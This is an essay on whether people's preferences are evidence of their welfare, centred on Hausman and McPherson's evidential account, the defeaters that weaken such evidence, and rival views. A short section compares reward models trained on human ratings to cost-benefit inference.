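# Preferences as Evidence of Welfare

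## Preferences, choices, utility and welfare

Welfare economics asks which policies and institutions leave people better off. It usually measures how well off people are by the extent to which they get what they prefer. Many economists also hold a constitutive account of welfare, on which being better off just is having one's preferences satisfied. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson proposed keeping the measure but replacing the constitutive account with an evidential one. On their account, people's preferences are good but fallible evidence of their welfare when they seek their own benefit and judge it well. Satisfying those preferences is not what welfare consists in. The difference matters to anyone who infers people's interests from their choices, including regulators who put a price on cleaner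 air and companies that train AI systems on users' ratings.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Many philosophers call it well-being and distinguish it from other kinds of value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, donating to a development charity may be morally good and good for the recipients, but whether it is good for the donor is an open question.

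### Jill and the glass of water

According to Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), a simple picture dominates mainstream economics. A person ranks the alternatives and takes the highest-ranked one that prices and availability allow, and its rank determines how well off she is. This picture links choice, preference, utility numbers and welfare, which can differ from one another. Hausman's example of Jill helps distinguish them. She has promised her husband to stay sober, and she drinks water with dinner although she could have wine.

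Jill's choice is an observable act, while her preference is a state of mind that ranks one option above another. Preferences, unlike desires, are always comparative, so Jill can desire both drinks but cannot prefer each to the other. Her choice alone does not reveal her preference, because it also depends on her beliefs. Suppose that Jill had made no promise and drank water only because she wrongly thought the bottle was empty. She would have made the same choice but had the opposite preference. Some economists nonetheless define preferences by choices, which lets them avoid asking what people believe. This approach is called revealed preference theory.

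Utility is a number that represents a ranking. Suppose Jill ranks water first, wine second and lemonade third. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 5 and 4, because only the order matters. Economists have proved that such numbers exist for any ranking that is complete (the person can compare every pair of options) and transitive (if she ranks water above wine and wine above lemonade, she ranks water above lemonade), given some further technical conditions. To "maximise utility" is therefore just to choose the highest-ranked option available. The word can cause confusion because it has also been used to mean pleasure or happiness. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a person's utility in modern welfare economics is only an index of how well her preferences are satisfied, and equating that index with her well-being is a controversial further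 step. Most welfare economists also assume that there is no meaningful way to compare degrees of preference satisfaction between people, so if Jill and her husband each have a utility of 3, it does not follow that their preferences are equally satisfied.

Jill's choice, ranking and utility numbers do not establish whether the evening goes better for her with water, which is a question about her welfare. Keeping her promise may steady her marriage, or the wine might have done no harm and she has a dull evening for nothing. Preference and welfare differ most when people act for others. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo describes someone who prefers to take on a harm in place of another person. She need not be irrational or misinformed, and she may well be worse off even though she gets exactly what she prefers.

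### Two senses of "prefer"

Hausman describes Jill's dinner in two ways, both in ordinary English. In the first, Jill drank water *despite* preferring wine, because of her promise. In the second, she drank water *because* she preferred to, although she would have preferred wine if she had not promised. Hausman calls the first preference "overall" because it reflects most of what matters to Jill but leaves out the promise, which competes with it. He calls the second "total" because it reflects everything that matters to her, including the promise.

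People also use "prefer" more loosely in everyday talk. Hausman (2012) notes in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food in the sense of enjoying it more, and that a waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer soup or salad only wants to know which to bring.

Hausman argues that economists need the total sense because they want to predict what people will do from their preferences and beliefs. If Jill's preferences left out her promise, an economist could know all her preferences and beliefs and still predict that she would choose wine. The economist Amartya Sen thought instead that someone who acts from commitment can choose against his own preference, as when a man on a plane lowers his window shade so that the passenger beside him can play a silly computer game. Hausman replies that the man accepts rules of courtesy and, given those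 rules, most prefers to lower the shade. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, finds this hard to believe as a description of the man, but agrees that economists who model strategic behaviour should include everything that motivates people in their preferences.

Fanciullo objects instead that "most of what matters" is too vague to define the overall sense. He proposes using attraction to make the distinction. A person who loathes the dentist and goes anyway wants to go only in the thin sense that something moves her to do it. Jill wants the wine in a fuller sense, because it attracts her, while nothing about keeping the promise does. Fanciullo calls a ranking that counts only genuine attractions and aversions a "genuine" preference, and one that counts whatever moves the person a "behavioural" preference. He argues that behavioural preferences are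 connected to choice and genuine preferences to welfare, so no single notion of preference can be connected to both in the way required.

The more considerations a preference includes, the better it predicts choice, but the more it reflects things that have little to do with the person's own good, such as duties, promises and the interests of strangers. In economics, "preference" without a qualifier means total preference, and economists use total preferences to measure welfare. A self-interested preference is narrower and aims at the person's own welfare, though its exact definition is disputed.

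### What welfare might consist in

Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three families, a division that goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

On mental-state theories, people are well off to the extent that they have certain experiences or states of mind. The best known of these theories is hedonism, which holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Opponents of hedonism usually cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences she liked, such as that of writing a great novel, without her knowing she was plugged in. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels from the inside.

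On preference-satisfaction theories, people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. As Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, a preference for some state of affairs is satisfied if that state of affairs comes about, and the person need not feel satisfied or even find out. If Jill prefers that a certain party win an election abroad, and it wins, her preference is satisfied whether or not she ever learns the result.

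According to objective-list theories, certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, make a person's life better whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics usually object that such a list is elitist. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid view, in which the listed goods benefit only people who also want or enjoy them.

The families of theories can disagree about one dinner. For a hedonist, which drink is better for Jill depends on how her evening and the next morning feel. An objective-list theorist would look at her health and her marriage. A theorist who counts all of Jill's actual preferences must say "water" without further inquiry, because water stands higher in her total ranking. That theorist must also say that whenever she willingly keeps a promise, doing so is better for her, however much she gives up.

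Economists had a practical reason to settle on preferences. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure, especially when comparing people, whereas choices can be observed and money offers a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the current dominance of desire theories, which are closely related to the preference view, to the rise of welfare economics. This history explains why the theory is convenient but gives no reason to think it is true.

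Preference-satisfaction theories come in three versions, and an example from the same encyclopedia shows how they differ. A young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood can stay in the monastery or work outside it as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what either job would be like, and he chooses to stay. On the *actual*-preference version, staying is better for him because he prefers it. On the *informed* version, his welfare depends on the preference he is able to form with accurate information and careful judgement, perhaps after some months in the kitchen and the garden. On the *ideal* version, it depends on the preference he would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought.

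The informed and ideal versions both set conditions on information and consistency (transitivity, for example), but the ideal version's are stricter. It rules out the incomplete knowledge and occasional inconsistent preferences that the informed version allows. Defenders of the informed version therefore have the awkward task of deciding how much information is enough, which Fumagalli thinks may reasonably vary with the person and the choice. The ideal version avoids that task, but it relies on the preferences of someone very unlike the actual monk, who might have no interest in what that person prefers. Hausman and McPherson reject all three versions as accounts of what welfare is, while Fumagalli defends the informed one.

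Some hard cases remain even when people are very well informed. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. Others take the case as proof that something besides informed desire must matter.

### From willingness to pay to welfare

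Governments apply the preference view in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses in money. Analysts usually measure the gains by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to have something. *Analyzing Benefits* (2024), a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for its analysts, names willingness to pay as the preferred measure of benefits. Analysts then subtract costs and use the net benefits to assess "the magnitude of expected net improvements in societal welfare".

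Suppose a rule would clean up a lake at a cost of $200,000 a year. Economists study what the 10,000 nearby residents spend on trips to cleaner lakes, or survey them, and estimate that each would pay at most $30 a year for clean water.

1. From the spending or the answers, the analyst infers a preference: each resident ranks a clean lake with any sum up to $30 less in the bank above a dirty lake with the money kept.
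2. The analyst adds up the sums, 10,000 times $30, and gets benefits of $300,000 a year.
3. Subtracting the cost leaves $100,000 in net benefits.
4. The analyst concludes that the rule raises welfare.

The theory of welfare comes in at the fourth step. Until then the analysis has dealt only with payments, rankings and sums. To go from "residents get something they rank above what they give up" to "residents are better off", the analyst has to assume either that getting what one prefers is what being better off consists in, or that in this case the preference is a reliable sign of it. No fact about the lake or about anyone's spending can supply that link. (The addition in the second step has an assumption of its own: it counts a dollar the same whoever would pay it, although $30 is a larger sacrifice for a poor resident than for a rich one.)

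### Evidence and defeaters

A thermometer reading of 39 °C is evidence of a fever. It raises the probability that the patient has a fever, because a hot body causes a high reading. But the reading is not the fever itself. Someone can get a reading of 39 °C for a healthy child by holding the thermometer under a hot tap, and a child with a fever still has it after the thermometer breaks. Doctors can use the reading without claiming that it is the same thing as a fever, if they have some idea of when thermometers go wrong.

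A *defeater* is a fact that removes or weakens the support a piece of evidence gives. If a child has just drunk hot tea, a high thermometer reading in the mouth is very weak evidence of fever. The tea doesn't show that the child is well, so the doctor has to wait or find another sign.

Preferences can have defeaters in the same way. Suppose one resident would pay $30 for a clean lake because she wrongly believes the lake is making her ill. Her mistake weakens the evidence her willingness to pay provides that a clean lake would be good for her, though she might still benefit from it, for instance by swimming there. Jill's promise is another defeater, but it involves no error. Once an observer learns why Jill drank water, her choice is much weaker evidence that water was better *for her*, because her ranking took into account what she owed to somebody else.

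On a constitutive account that equates welfare with satisfying actual preferences, the resident is better off getting what she prefers, even though her preference rests on a false belief. If welfare instead consists in satisfying informed preferences, the false belief can disqualify her preference, and her welfare depends on what she would prefer without it. On the evidential account, her preference is still evidence of her welfare, but weaker evidence, to be weighed with whatever else is known about lakes and health.

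### How human feedback trains an AI system

Developers of AI systems also collect preferences. In the common method for training language models (systems that produce text), people see two answers to the same request and mark the one they find better. The developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. In the usual version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person will pick one answer over the other. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for changing its earlier behaviour too much. Developers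 can also use other reactions, such as a thumbs-up from a user. The score is much like a utility number because it represents a pattern in what people picked. Treating a high score as a sign that an answer is good for its reader makes the same inference as the fourth step of the lake calculation. It also requires a further inference, because the people who compare the answers are often not the people who will use them.

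## The argument that preferences are only evidence of welfare

Philosophers and economists treated desires as evidence long before Hausman and McPherson did. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that happiness is desirable on the grounds that "the sole evidence it is possible to produce that anything is desirable" is that people do desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. G. E. Moore later objected that the comparison fails, since "visible" means able to be seen and "desirable" means worth desiring. This objection is strong if Mill took desire to prove that a thing is worth desiring, but weaker if he meant "evidence" literally, because evidence can mislead. Mill did think some people's desires were better evidence than others'. In chapter 2, he compared pleasures by relying on people who knew both well and disregarding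 those who knew only one.

The economist A. C. Pigou made the same kind of inference for a practical purpose. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, which economists cannot measure directly, though they can study the part that can be related to money. The money a person offers for a thing measures how strongly he desires it, and his desire indicates how much satisfaction he expects from it. Pigou trusted this inference for most goods that people buy for their own use, such as food and clothing, but not for choices between the present and the future, because he thought people see future pleasures as smaller than they are. A young worker's weak desire for a pension would then be poor evidence of how much it will benefit her at seventy.

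Later welfare economists gave up Pigou's view of welfare but kept measuring preferences. Many came to regard preference satisfaction as welfare itself, whereas Pigou had treated desire only as an indicator of it. John Harsanyi, for example, held to a principle of "preference autonomy", on which a person's own preferences are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for him.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon criticised the informed version of this view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A theory that counts only informed desires requires people to understand what they desire, including whatever makes it worth having. Scanlon argued that those features explain why getting the thing is good for them, and that the desire itself adds little. Suppose that someone who knows music well wants to learn the cello. Her desire is evidence that playing would be worthwhile for her, because she knows enough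 to judge. But if playing does benefit her, the benefit comes from the things she sees in it, such as the sound and the company of other players.

### Why welfare is not preference satisfaction

Hausman and McPherson start from two observations they consider obvious: people's preferences do not always aim at their own good, and people who do aim at their own good sometimes prefer what is worse for them because they hold false beliefs. *The Evidential Solution?* (Pach 2020), a bachelor's thesis that follows their article closely, describes a person who, entirely out of self-interest, makes sacrifices in this life to be better off in the next. If there is no afterlife, satisfying this preference leaves the person with the sacrifices and nothing in return.

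Preferences also change. Weig (2019), in *Hausman's Evidential View of Preferences*, another bachelor's thesis, reports Hausman's example of his son, who as a child wanted to drive a gravel truck more than he wanted any other job and later changed his mind. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, we have to decide which of the two counts. Pach points out that choosing the later one because the son knew himself better by then assumes that one preference can reflect a person's good better than another, so something besides preference must matter. People can also have conflicting preferences at the same time. Pach buys a packet of biscuits because he is hungry, then leaves it unopened at home because he also prefers to eat healthily. He can't use the theory to determine whether eating the biscuits would make him better off.

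Economists and philosophers often respond by "laundering" preferences, which means replacing the actual-preference theory with something close to the ideal one. Laundering deals with the believer's mistake, and it may deal with the biscuits too. It also gives economists a reason to keep using actual preferences to measure welfare. On what Hausman and McPherson call the approximation view, welfare is the satisfaction of laundered preferences, and actual preferences are a fair measure of it as long as they come close to the laundered ones.

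Hausman and McPherson reject this as well, because they think laundering leaves in place the basic mistake of supposing that preferring something makes it better for a person. They think it does not, however carefully she has thought about it. They mention a wish to be a chimera, a creature made up of parts of different animals. Someone might get this wish and be indifferent to the result. Pach makes the point with a student, Daniel, who prefers that Rotterdam build a bridge across the river Maas rather than a tunnel. If the city builds the bridge and Daniel is pleased, his pleasure may make him better off. If he hears the news and feels nothing, he has got what he preferred, but there seems to be no reason to think he has gained.

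They also argue that the laundered theory is circular. It explains welfare by the preferences that aim at the person's own welfare, but separating those preferences from the others already requires some idea of welfare.

A defender of laundering can reply that a well-informed person would foresee that he would feel nothing living as a chimera, and would drop the wish. That reply seems to concede the main point. He foresees a fact about how his life would go, and his preference changes in response to it, much as the musician's desire responded to what is good about playing the cello. The defender can still insist that feeling nothing is bad for him only because he would prefer to feel something. Hausman and McPherson think this gets the order of explanation the wrong way round. The disagreement rests on intuitions about whether his preference explains why feeling nothing is bad for him, or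 the reverse.

### When preferences are good evidence

Hausman and McPherson think that even if preference satisfaction is not welfare, a cost-benefit analyst who adds up what people would pay may still be measuring something useful. Their article sets two conditions for this. If people are concerned with their own interests, they tend to prefer what they believe is better for them. If they are also reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests, their beliefs are usually right. An analyst can therefore infer from a person's preference what she believes is good for her, and from that belief what is actually good for her.

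In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch finds that Hausman's later work assumes three things: people have true beliefs about their options, they are competent judges of what is good for them, and their choices aim at their own welfare. The condition about motives in the 2009 article is the same as the third assumption. The condition about judgement covers the first two, because people can judge badly either by getting the facts wrong or by misjudging what the facts mean for them.

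Hersch illustrates all three with a drink that contains arsenic. A woman will not drink it if she knows it would kill her, sees that dying would be bad for her, and is choosing for her own sake. If she has never heard of arsenic, she may drink it. She may also drink it knowingly if that is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people is poisoned. In both cases, an observer can learn very little from her choice about what is good for her.

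Hersch's assumptions are about choices, while Hausman and McPherson's conditions are about preferences. The difference matters when people fail to do what they think best, as smokers sometimes do.

Hausman and McPherson claim that other people's judgements of a person's welfare are usually less accurate than her own preferences, though they do not claim that preferences are especially accurate. According to Pach, they give two reasons. One is that a person generally knows more about her own circumstances than a government does and cares more about how her life goes. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary man or woman knows his or her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The other reason is that individuals' mistakes are less systematic than an official's.

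The example of an analyst valuing a lake clean-up shows how much the second reason matters. Suppose clean water is worth $30 a year to each of the 10,000 residents, but each misjudges this by around $10, some too high and some too low. The errors mostly cancel, so the average answer will typically be off by about ten cents, and the $300,000 total by about $1,000. If an official instead sets one value for everyone and makes a mistake of the same size, putting it at $20, he will estimate the benefits at $200,000. The clean-up costs exactly that much, so a worthwhile project will appear to have no net benefit.

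The calculation works only if the residents' errors are independent. If a local newspaper wrongly reports that the lake causes cancer, thousands of people will all overestimate the benefit, and asking more people will not correct the error. Pigou described a shared error of this kind when he complained that nearly everyone sees the future on a reduced scale.

Preferences may also be the best evidence of welfare available without being good evidence. If residents and officials both know almost nothing about a chemical, the residents' preferences may be the better guide but still a bad one. Sarch, a philosopher, accepts that preferences provide some evidence but thinks Hausman and McPherson still have to show that it is reliable enough. In *Hedonism and welfare economics* (2010), Hausman argued that the objections to treating welfare as happiness are serious enough that economists do better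 to use preferences. This is a reason to choose preferences over happiness, but it does little to show how reliable preferences are.

### Doing without a theory of welfare

Unlike Pigou, Hausman and McPherson offer no theory of welfare to explain what preferences are evidence of, and they regard this as an advantage. Philosophers have not agreed on what welfare is, and if economists had to settle the question first, they could not measure anything for a very long time. Hausman and McPherson therefore argue that welfare economics does not depend on any philosophical theory of welfare. A hedonist can accept that people tend to prefer what will bring them pleasure, and an objective-list theorist can accept that they tend to prefer what will bring them health and friendship, so both can use the same preferences as evidence.

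The conditions are hard to check, because nobody can say that a person is a good judge of her own welfare without some idea of what her welfare involves. Hausman admits this in a passage of his 2012 book that Hersch quotes, where he writes that an economist cannot treat preferences as evidence without "some notion of what is good for people". He thinks ordinary platitudes supply enough of one, such as that enjoyment adds to people's welfare and that illness reduces it. A person can accept both without having a view about what is good for people in itself, or why.

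Platitudes hold other things being equal. Hersch gives the example that spending a weekend on recreation is better for a person than spending it at work. This remains true as a general claim even if Casey would be better off skipping rock climbing this particular weekend to earn an extra million dollars at work. Hersch also suggests finding out whether something is a platitude by asking people whether they agree with it. He leaves open how many would have to agree, and whether to ask everyone or only the officials making the decision.

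If economists already know that illness is bad for people, why should they study preferences at all? Hersch answers, in what he presents as the most charitable reading of Hausman, that economists can use platitudes to test preferences, and then use preferences where no platitude applies. For example, no platitude settles whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. But suppose that pupils who buy their own clothes regularly avoid fabrics that give them a rash and shoes that hurt. Everyone agrees that rashes and sore feet are bad, so the pupils seem to judge well and to pursue their own comfort when they shop for clothes. An official then has some reason to trust their preference between cotton and polyester too, although she cannot check it independently.

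The inference from one case to another is only as good as the similarity between them. Buying one shirt resembles buying another, since the buyer wears it the next day and learns from the result. Hersch also discusses whether the state should require people to have health insurance. Someone may buy insurance a few times in her life and never learn whether she chose well, so her success in choosing shirts is little reason to trust her choice of insurance. Platitudes therefore help most with familiar, repeated choices, but officials most need guidance on unfamiliar ones. Hersch grants for the sake of argument that the inference is sound. He objects instead that platitudes would support other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction, just as well.

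### Little reason to satisfy a preference

In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) applies the evidential account to policy. He argues that the best reason to satisfy people's preferences is that in some circumstances those preferences are good evidence of what will benefit people. In other circumstances, he writes, there is "little reason to satisfy preferences".

This is a strong conclusion, since much economic advice assumes that giving people what they prefer is valuable in itself. Hausman does not claim that policy should consider only welfare, and he notes that most economists would also count freedom, rights and justice. A government may have to respect a foolish choice because the chooser has a right to make it. Hersch adds that an elected government might aim to carry out the will of the people. Both are reasons to let people have what they prefer, whether or not it benefits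 them. An economist who relies on these reasons should say so and not describe the result as a gain in welfare.

An economist who finds that a preference rests on a mistake still has to look for other evidence of what would help the person. A doctor is in the same position when a patient has just drunk hot tea, because the thermometer reading is no longer reliable evidence of a fever.

### What can defeat the evidence

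Each way the conditions can fail gives rise to a defeater. Economists need to tell these defeaters apart because they require different remedies. Seven kinds recur in the literature.

The simplest reason a preference can be poor evidence of welfare is that it rests on a false belief. Leiter Reports (2004), a philosophy blog, gives the example of Richard, who wants Mexican food and goes to a cheap restaurant nearby, not knowing that the salsa is full of salmonella. Two days later he dies of food poisoning. In another of the blog's examples, John is wrong about himself. He goes to graduate school to become a professional philosopher and discovers too late that he lacks the ability. Even so, a preference that rests on a false belief may contain some usable evidence. Richard's choice is no evidence that this meal was good for him, but it still suggests that he would have enjoyed Mexican food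 from a clean kitchen. An analyst who knows what the mistake was can often work out the underlying preference.

People can also have the facts right and still *judge their own good poorly*. Pach retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man wears a machine with 1,000 settings, each barely noticeably more painful than the last. Every week he may move up one setting in return for €10,000. Each step seems worth taking, but he ends up in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at zero. He knew throughout how much pain each step would add. His preferences are circular, since he prefers each setting to the one before and the starting point to the last. An economist who looked at any single week would conclude that he was becoming better off, but for at least one week that conclusion must be wrong. Giving him more information about the next setting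 would not help. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a desire to count blades of grass might also survive knowledge of every relevant fact, and might contain no logical error.

*Other aims*, such as Jill's promise, are different because the person makes no mistake. In one of Hersch's examples, a mildly hungry woman gives her sandwich to a famished stranger, knowing that she will stay hungry herself. Weig describes someone who prefers that more girls around the world attend primary school. A rise in enrolment satisfies this preference without directly affecting that person's own life. Such cases are common in economics because economists work with total preferences. More information or reflection would not, and should not, make the woman keep her sandwich, so the remedy is to find out what the preference was for.

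A smoker can know that she could give up, judge correctly that smoking is bad for her, and still light another cigarette. Hersch attributes this to *weakness of will* and treats it as a failure to aim at one's own welfare. If she prefers to stop, all things considered, and smokes anyway, then her preference is good evidence of her welfare and her choice is misleading. If instead her craving has changed what she prefers at that moment, her preference no longer matches her own judgement, and the judgement is the better guide. Either way, an economist who has only cigarette sales figures will draw the wrong conclusion about her welfare. He could do better by asking her, or by looking at what she does when she is not craving a cigarette, such as paying for a course to help her stop.

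Weig quotes Hausman as asking that preferences be "self-interested, well-informed, and undistorted". The last word covers defects in how a preference came about, such as manipulation, that the conditions about motive and judgement can easily miss. Suppose a salesman spends an afternoon telling an elderly man about burglaries until the man wants a $5,000 alarm system more than anything else he could buy. Even if every story is true and the man is thinking only of his own safety, his preference is weak evidence that the alarm would be good for him, because the salesman chose the stories to earn a commission and would have told them to anyone. Pach notes that Hausman and McPherson have the same worry about preferences that come from years of manipulation or oppression.

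*Adaptation to deprivation* can change preferences without anyone manipulating them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so on the actual-preference version of the constitutive account he loses nothing by going without them. In Amartya Sen's much more serious examples, a destitute beggar or a subjugated housewife may learn to want very little, because wanting more would only bring disappointment. If a survey finds that the housewife prefers her present life to taking a job, she may be right. But her answer is weak evidence, because she might well have given it even if a job would have been far better for her.

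A preference that has adapted to circumstances can still be good evidence of welfare. Elster distinguished the fox from people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, and from people who try something and learn that they like it. An injured runner who takes up swimming and comes to prefer it has adapted to her circumstances, but her preference is good evidence because she has done both. The beggar and the housewife have usually had no chance to compare. An observer therefore needs to know a person's history to judge whether adaptation undermines the evidence, and may have to treat two people with identical rankings differently.

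In the remaining case, the person has *no settled preference* for the choice to reveal. Many choices simply follow the default, the option a person gets by doing nothing. Suppose that two offices have 100 similar employees each and offer the same pension plan. In one office the employer enrols everyone who does not object, and 80 people stay in. In the other, employees have to sign up, and 30 do. Presumably anyone who would sign up would also stay in if already enrolled. Then about 30 in every 100 want the plan enough to act, about 20 want to avoid it enough to act, and the other 50 end up wherever the employer puts them. An economist who studied only the first office would count those 50 as preferring the plan, and one who studied only the second would count them as preferring to stay out. Some of the 50 may have a mild preference but find the form too much trouble, while others may never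 have thought about it. Their choices do not distinguish the two groups, and correcting a belief or removing a temptation would not uncover a preference in the second group, because they have not yet formed one.

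## Objections to the evidential account, and its rivals

Economists who treat preferences as evidence of welfare need a way to judge how strong that evidence is. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough to use, or are in some other sense the best evidence available. Showing either requires a clear definition of "self-interested", and each of the term's three natural readings raises problems.

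### What "self-interested" means

A preference might count as self-interested if it is about the person who has it. A wish to be fit would pass this test, but a wish that more girls attend school would not. The test is easy to apply but classifies preferences badly. It would count a woman's wish to run a marathon on a broken ankle to raise money for a hospital as self-interested, although running it would harm her. It would exclude a father's wish that his daughter recover from an illness, although his own life will probably go much better if she does.

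On another reading, a preference is self-interested if satisfying it really would serve the person's interests. Self-interested preferences are then excellent evidence of welfare, but an economist has to know what is good for someone before she can identify that person's self-interested preferences, so they cannot help her learn what that is.

Hausman and McPherson's own argument fits best with a reading on which a person's preferences are self-interested if she prefers one option to another exactly when she believes it is better for her. Suppose Ana believes that retiring would be better for her but prefers to go on working, because her wages pay for her brother's care. Her preference fails the test, so it is a poor guide to her welfare. Among people who pass, preferences and beliefs about welfare always match, so an economist could infer the same things from either.

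If self-interested people prefer whatever they believe is better for them, then the view that welfare consists in satisfying self-interested preferences has an awkward implication: they can never be wrong about what is better for them. This is much less of a problem for the evidential account. Hausman and McPherson already hold that a preference is evidence because it shows what a person believes about her own good, and they allow that the belief may be false. Economists start from preferences because they can observe what people buy more easily than what people think. But if preferences are evidence because they show beliefs about welfare, economists could also ask people for those beliefs directly, and some surveys already collect them.

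### How reliable, and compared with what?

How reliable a preference has to be depends on what an official will do with it. If she misjudges which fabric would be better for pupils, some of them will itch until the school changes the uniform. A similar mistake about a vaccine could kill people. So a single threshold for "reliable enough" is unlikely to suit every decision, and it is reasonable to ask Hausman and McPherson for a way to estimate how reliable preferences are in a given kind of choice.

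To estimate how reliably preferences indicate welfare, an economist has to compare the two in cases where she can judge welfare by other means. Hausman's platitudes provide such cases. Suppose platitudes settle which option is better in 50 choices, and people prefer the better option in 45 of them. Platitudes settle these cases because they are easy, and the people choosing presumably found them easy too. People may therefore do much worse than 90 per cent on the choices that platitudes leave open, where no similar check is available.

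Showing that preferences are the *best* evidence of welfare requires comparing them with other evidence on the same cases. Hausman and McPherson compare them with other people's judgements, but leave out the person's own survey answers, her medical records, and what people who made the same choice later thought of it.

Hausman and McPherson also say that preferences can indicate welfare "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts". Fumagalli, citing Sarch, doubts this because it is hard to establish that a preference is reliable without relying on a particular theory. Nozick's experience machine shows why. Suppose 100 people understand what the machine does and 90 refuse to plug in. A hedonist who is sure that the machine would give them more pleasure must conclude that the 90 preferred what was worse for them. An objective-list theorist who values real achievement and real friends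 can conclude that they judged well. Both can agree that preferences are usually evidence of welfare, but they will still disagree about these 90 people and about anyone who turns down a comfortable job for a punishing one she admires.

Hausman could answer that economists seldom have to value experience machines. In a passage that Fumagalli quotes, he writes that knowing health and enjoyment usually contribute to welfare "gives content to talk of welfare without defining the term". This is enough for choices on which theories of welfare agree, such as choices between shirts. Fumagalli objects that the theories disagree in many other cases, so an economist then has to take a side.

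The condition that people be good judges raises a related worry. According to Fumagalli, Sarch objects that ideal-preference theories become "unilluminating" if complete information includes knowledge of the true theory of welfare. Such theories would then explain welfare by what someone would prefer if she already knew what welfare was. The evidential account escapes this objection because it isn't meant to explain what welfare is. A person can also judge welfare well without a theory of it, as a cook can tell that a soup needs salt without a theory of flavour.

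### Surveys and statistics pass the same test

Hausman uses platitudes to decide when preferences are good evidence of welfare. Hersch objects that an official can use the same platitudes to decide when other measures are good evidence. These measures include surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, and government figures on life expectancy, literacy and crime. In the Day Reconstruction Method, people divide the previous day into episodes and report how strongly they felt various emotions in each. Researchers have also designed narrower measures, such as a questionnaire for people with spinal fractures caused by osteoporosis.

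Hersch takes it to be a platitude that people can usually tell how well their own lives are going. If so, an official has the same sort of reason to trust life-satisfaction surveys as to trust preferences. Officials can also use platitudes to spot unreliable survey answers. In one experiment Hersch cites, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. In others, a chocolate bar or a win for the German football team had a similar effect. Everyone knows that ten cents hardly changes how a life is going, so these answers are poor evidence, just as a purchase based on a mistake is.

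Hersch agrees that an official should use preferences if platitudes rule out only the survey. But platitudes may instead rule out only preferences, support both measures, or have no bearing on either, as with school uniforms and compulsory health insurance. When they support both measures and the measures conflict, an official who follows Hausman has no reason to favour preferences. Hersch thinks such conflicts matter for policy. He points to the dispute over whether economic growth makes nations happier, and to a study in which colonoscopy patients' preferences were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted.

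Hausman could reply that he never claimed that the account applies widely. Fumagalli quotes him as admitting that the conditions of the evidential account, taken together, "are often not met". This reply answers examples of ignorant or reckless choosers, but not Hersch's difficult cases, in which people do meet the conditions and another measure still gives the opposite result.

A second reply is that markets produce prices for millions of goods, whereas somebody has to pay for every survey. Hersch accepts that preferences may be easier to measure and to handle mathematically, but says that this gives no reason to think they are *better* measures of welfare. He is right that cost and convenience give no such reason, but one practical advantage does bear on the evidence. A survey question about life as a whole will hardly register whether a town has a clean lake, just as bathroom scales will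 not register a letter, but willingness to pay can pick up a difference of $30 a year. So for small changes, preferences may provide evidence where surveys provide none. This advantage does not extend to large changes, such as losing a job, which surveys also detect.

Officials could also pool the measures. Hersch agrees that they can be more confident when the measures agree, but he thinks pooling fails when they conflict. It need not always fail, because a conflict is a reason to look for a defeater. For example, an official can discount a jump in a town's reported satisfaction in the week its team wins the cup, or a rise in sales of a drink after a misleading advertisement. She could also give more weight to whichever measure has agreed more often with platitudes in the past.

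A measure's track record, however, depends on which platitudes it is tested against. Platitudes about enjoyment tend to favour surveys of people's feelings, while platitudes about health favour medical statistics. An official who decides which platitudes to include has therefore partly chosen a theory of welfare. Hersch concludes that when measures conflict, officials must commit to a theory, choose a measure on practical grounds, or stop trying to promote welfare through policy. He is too pessimistic about conflicts in which one measure has a defeater, but Hausman has no answer to him when neither does.

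### Making informed preferences constitutive

In response to these difficulties, Fumagalli holds, unlike Hausman and McPherson, that satisfying *informed* preferences is at least a plausible account of what welfare consists in, and that economists are therefore justified in relying on it. He thinks the evidential account has "quite a limited domain of applicability", since an economist has little to go on when its conditions fail or when she cannot tell whether they hold.

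He has to meet the objection that preferring something does not make it good for a person. He answers partly by distinguishing fundamental from intermediate constituents of welfare. The musician wants to learn the cello for the sound and for the company of other players. An informed-preference theorist can accept that music and company are good for her in themselves, as intermediate constituents of her welfare that count because she has an informed preference for them. This makes the theory compatible with many different goods, but it does not show that her preference explains why they are good for her, and Hausman and McPherson deny that it does.

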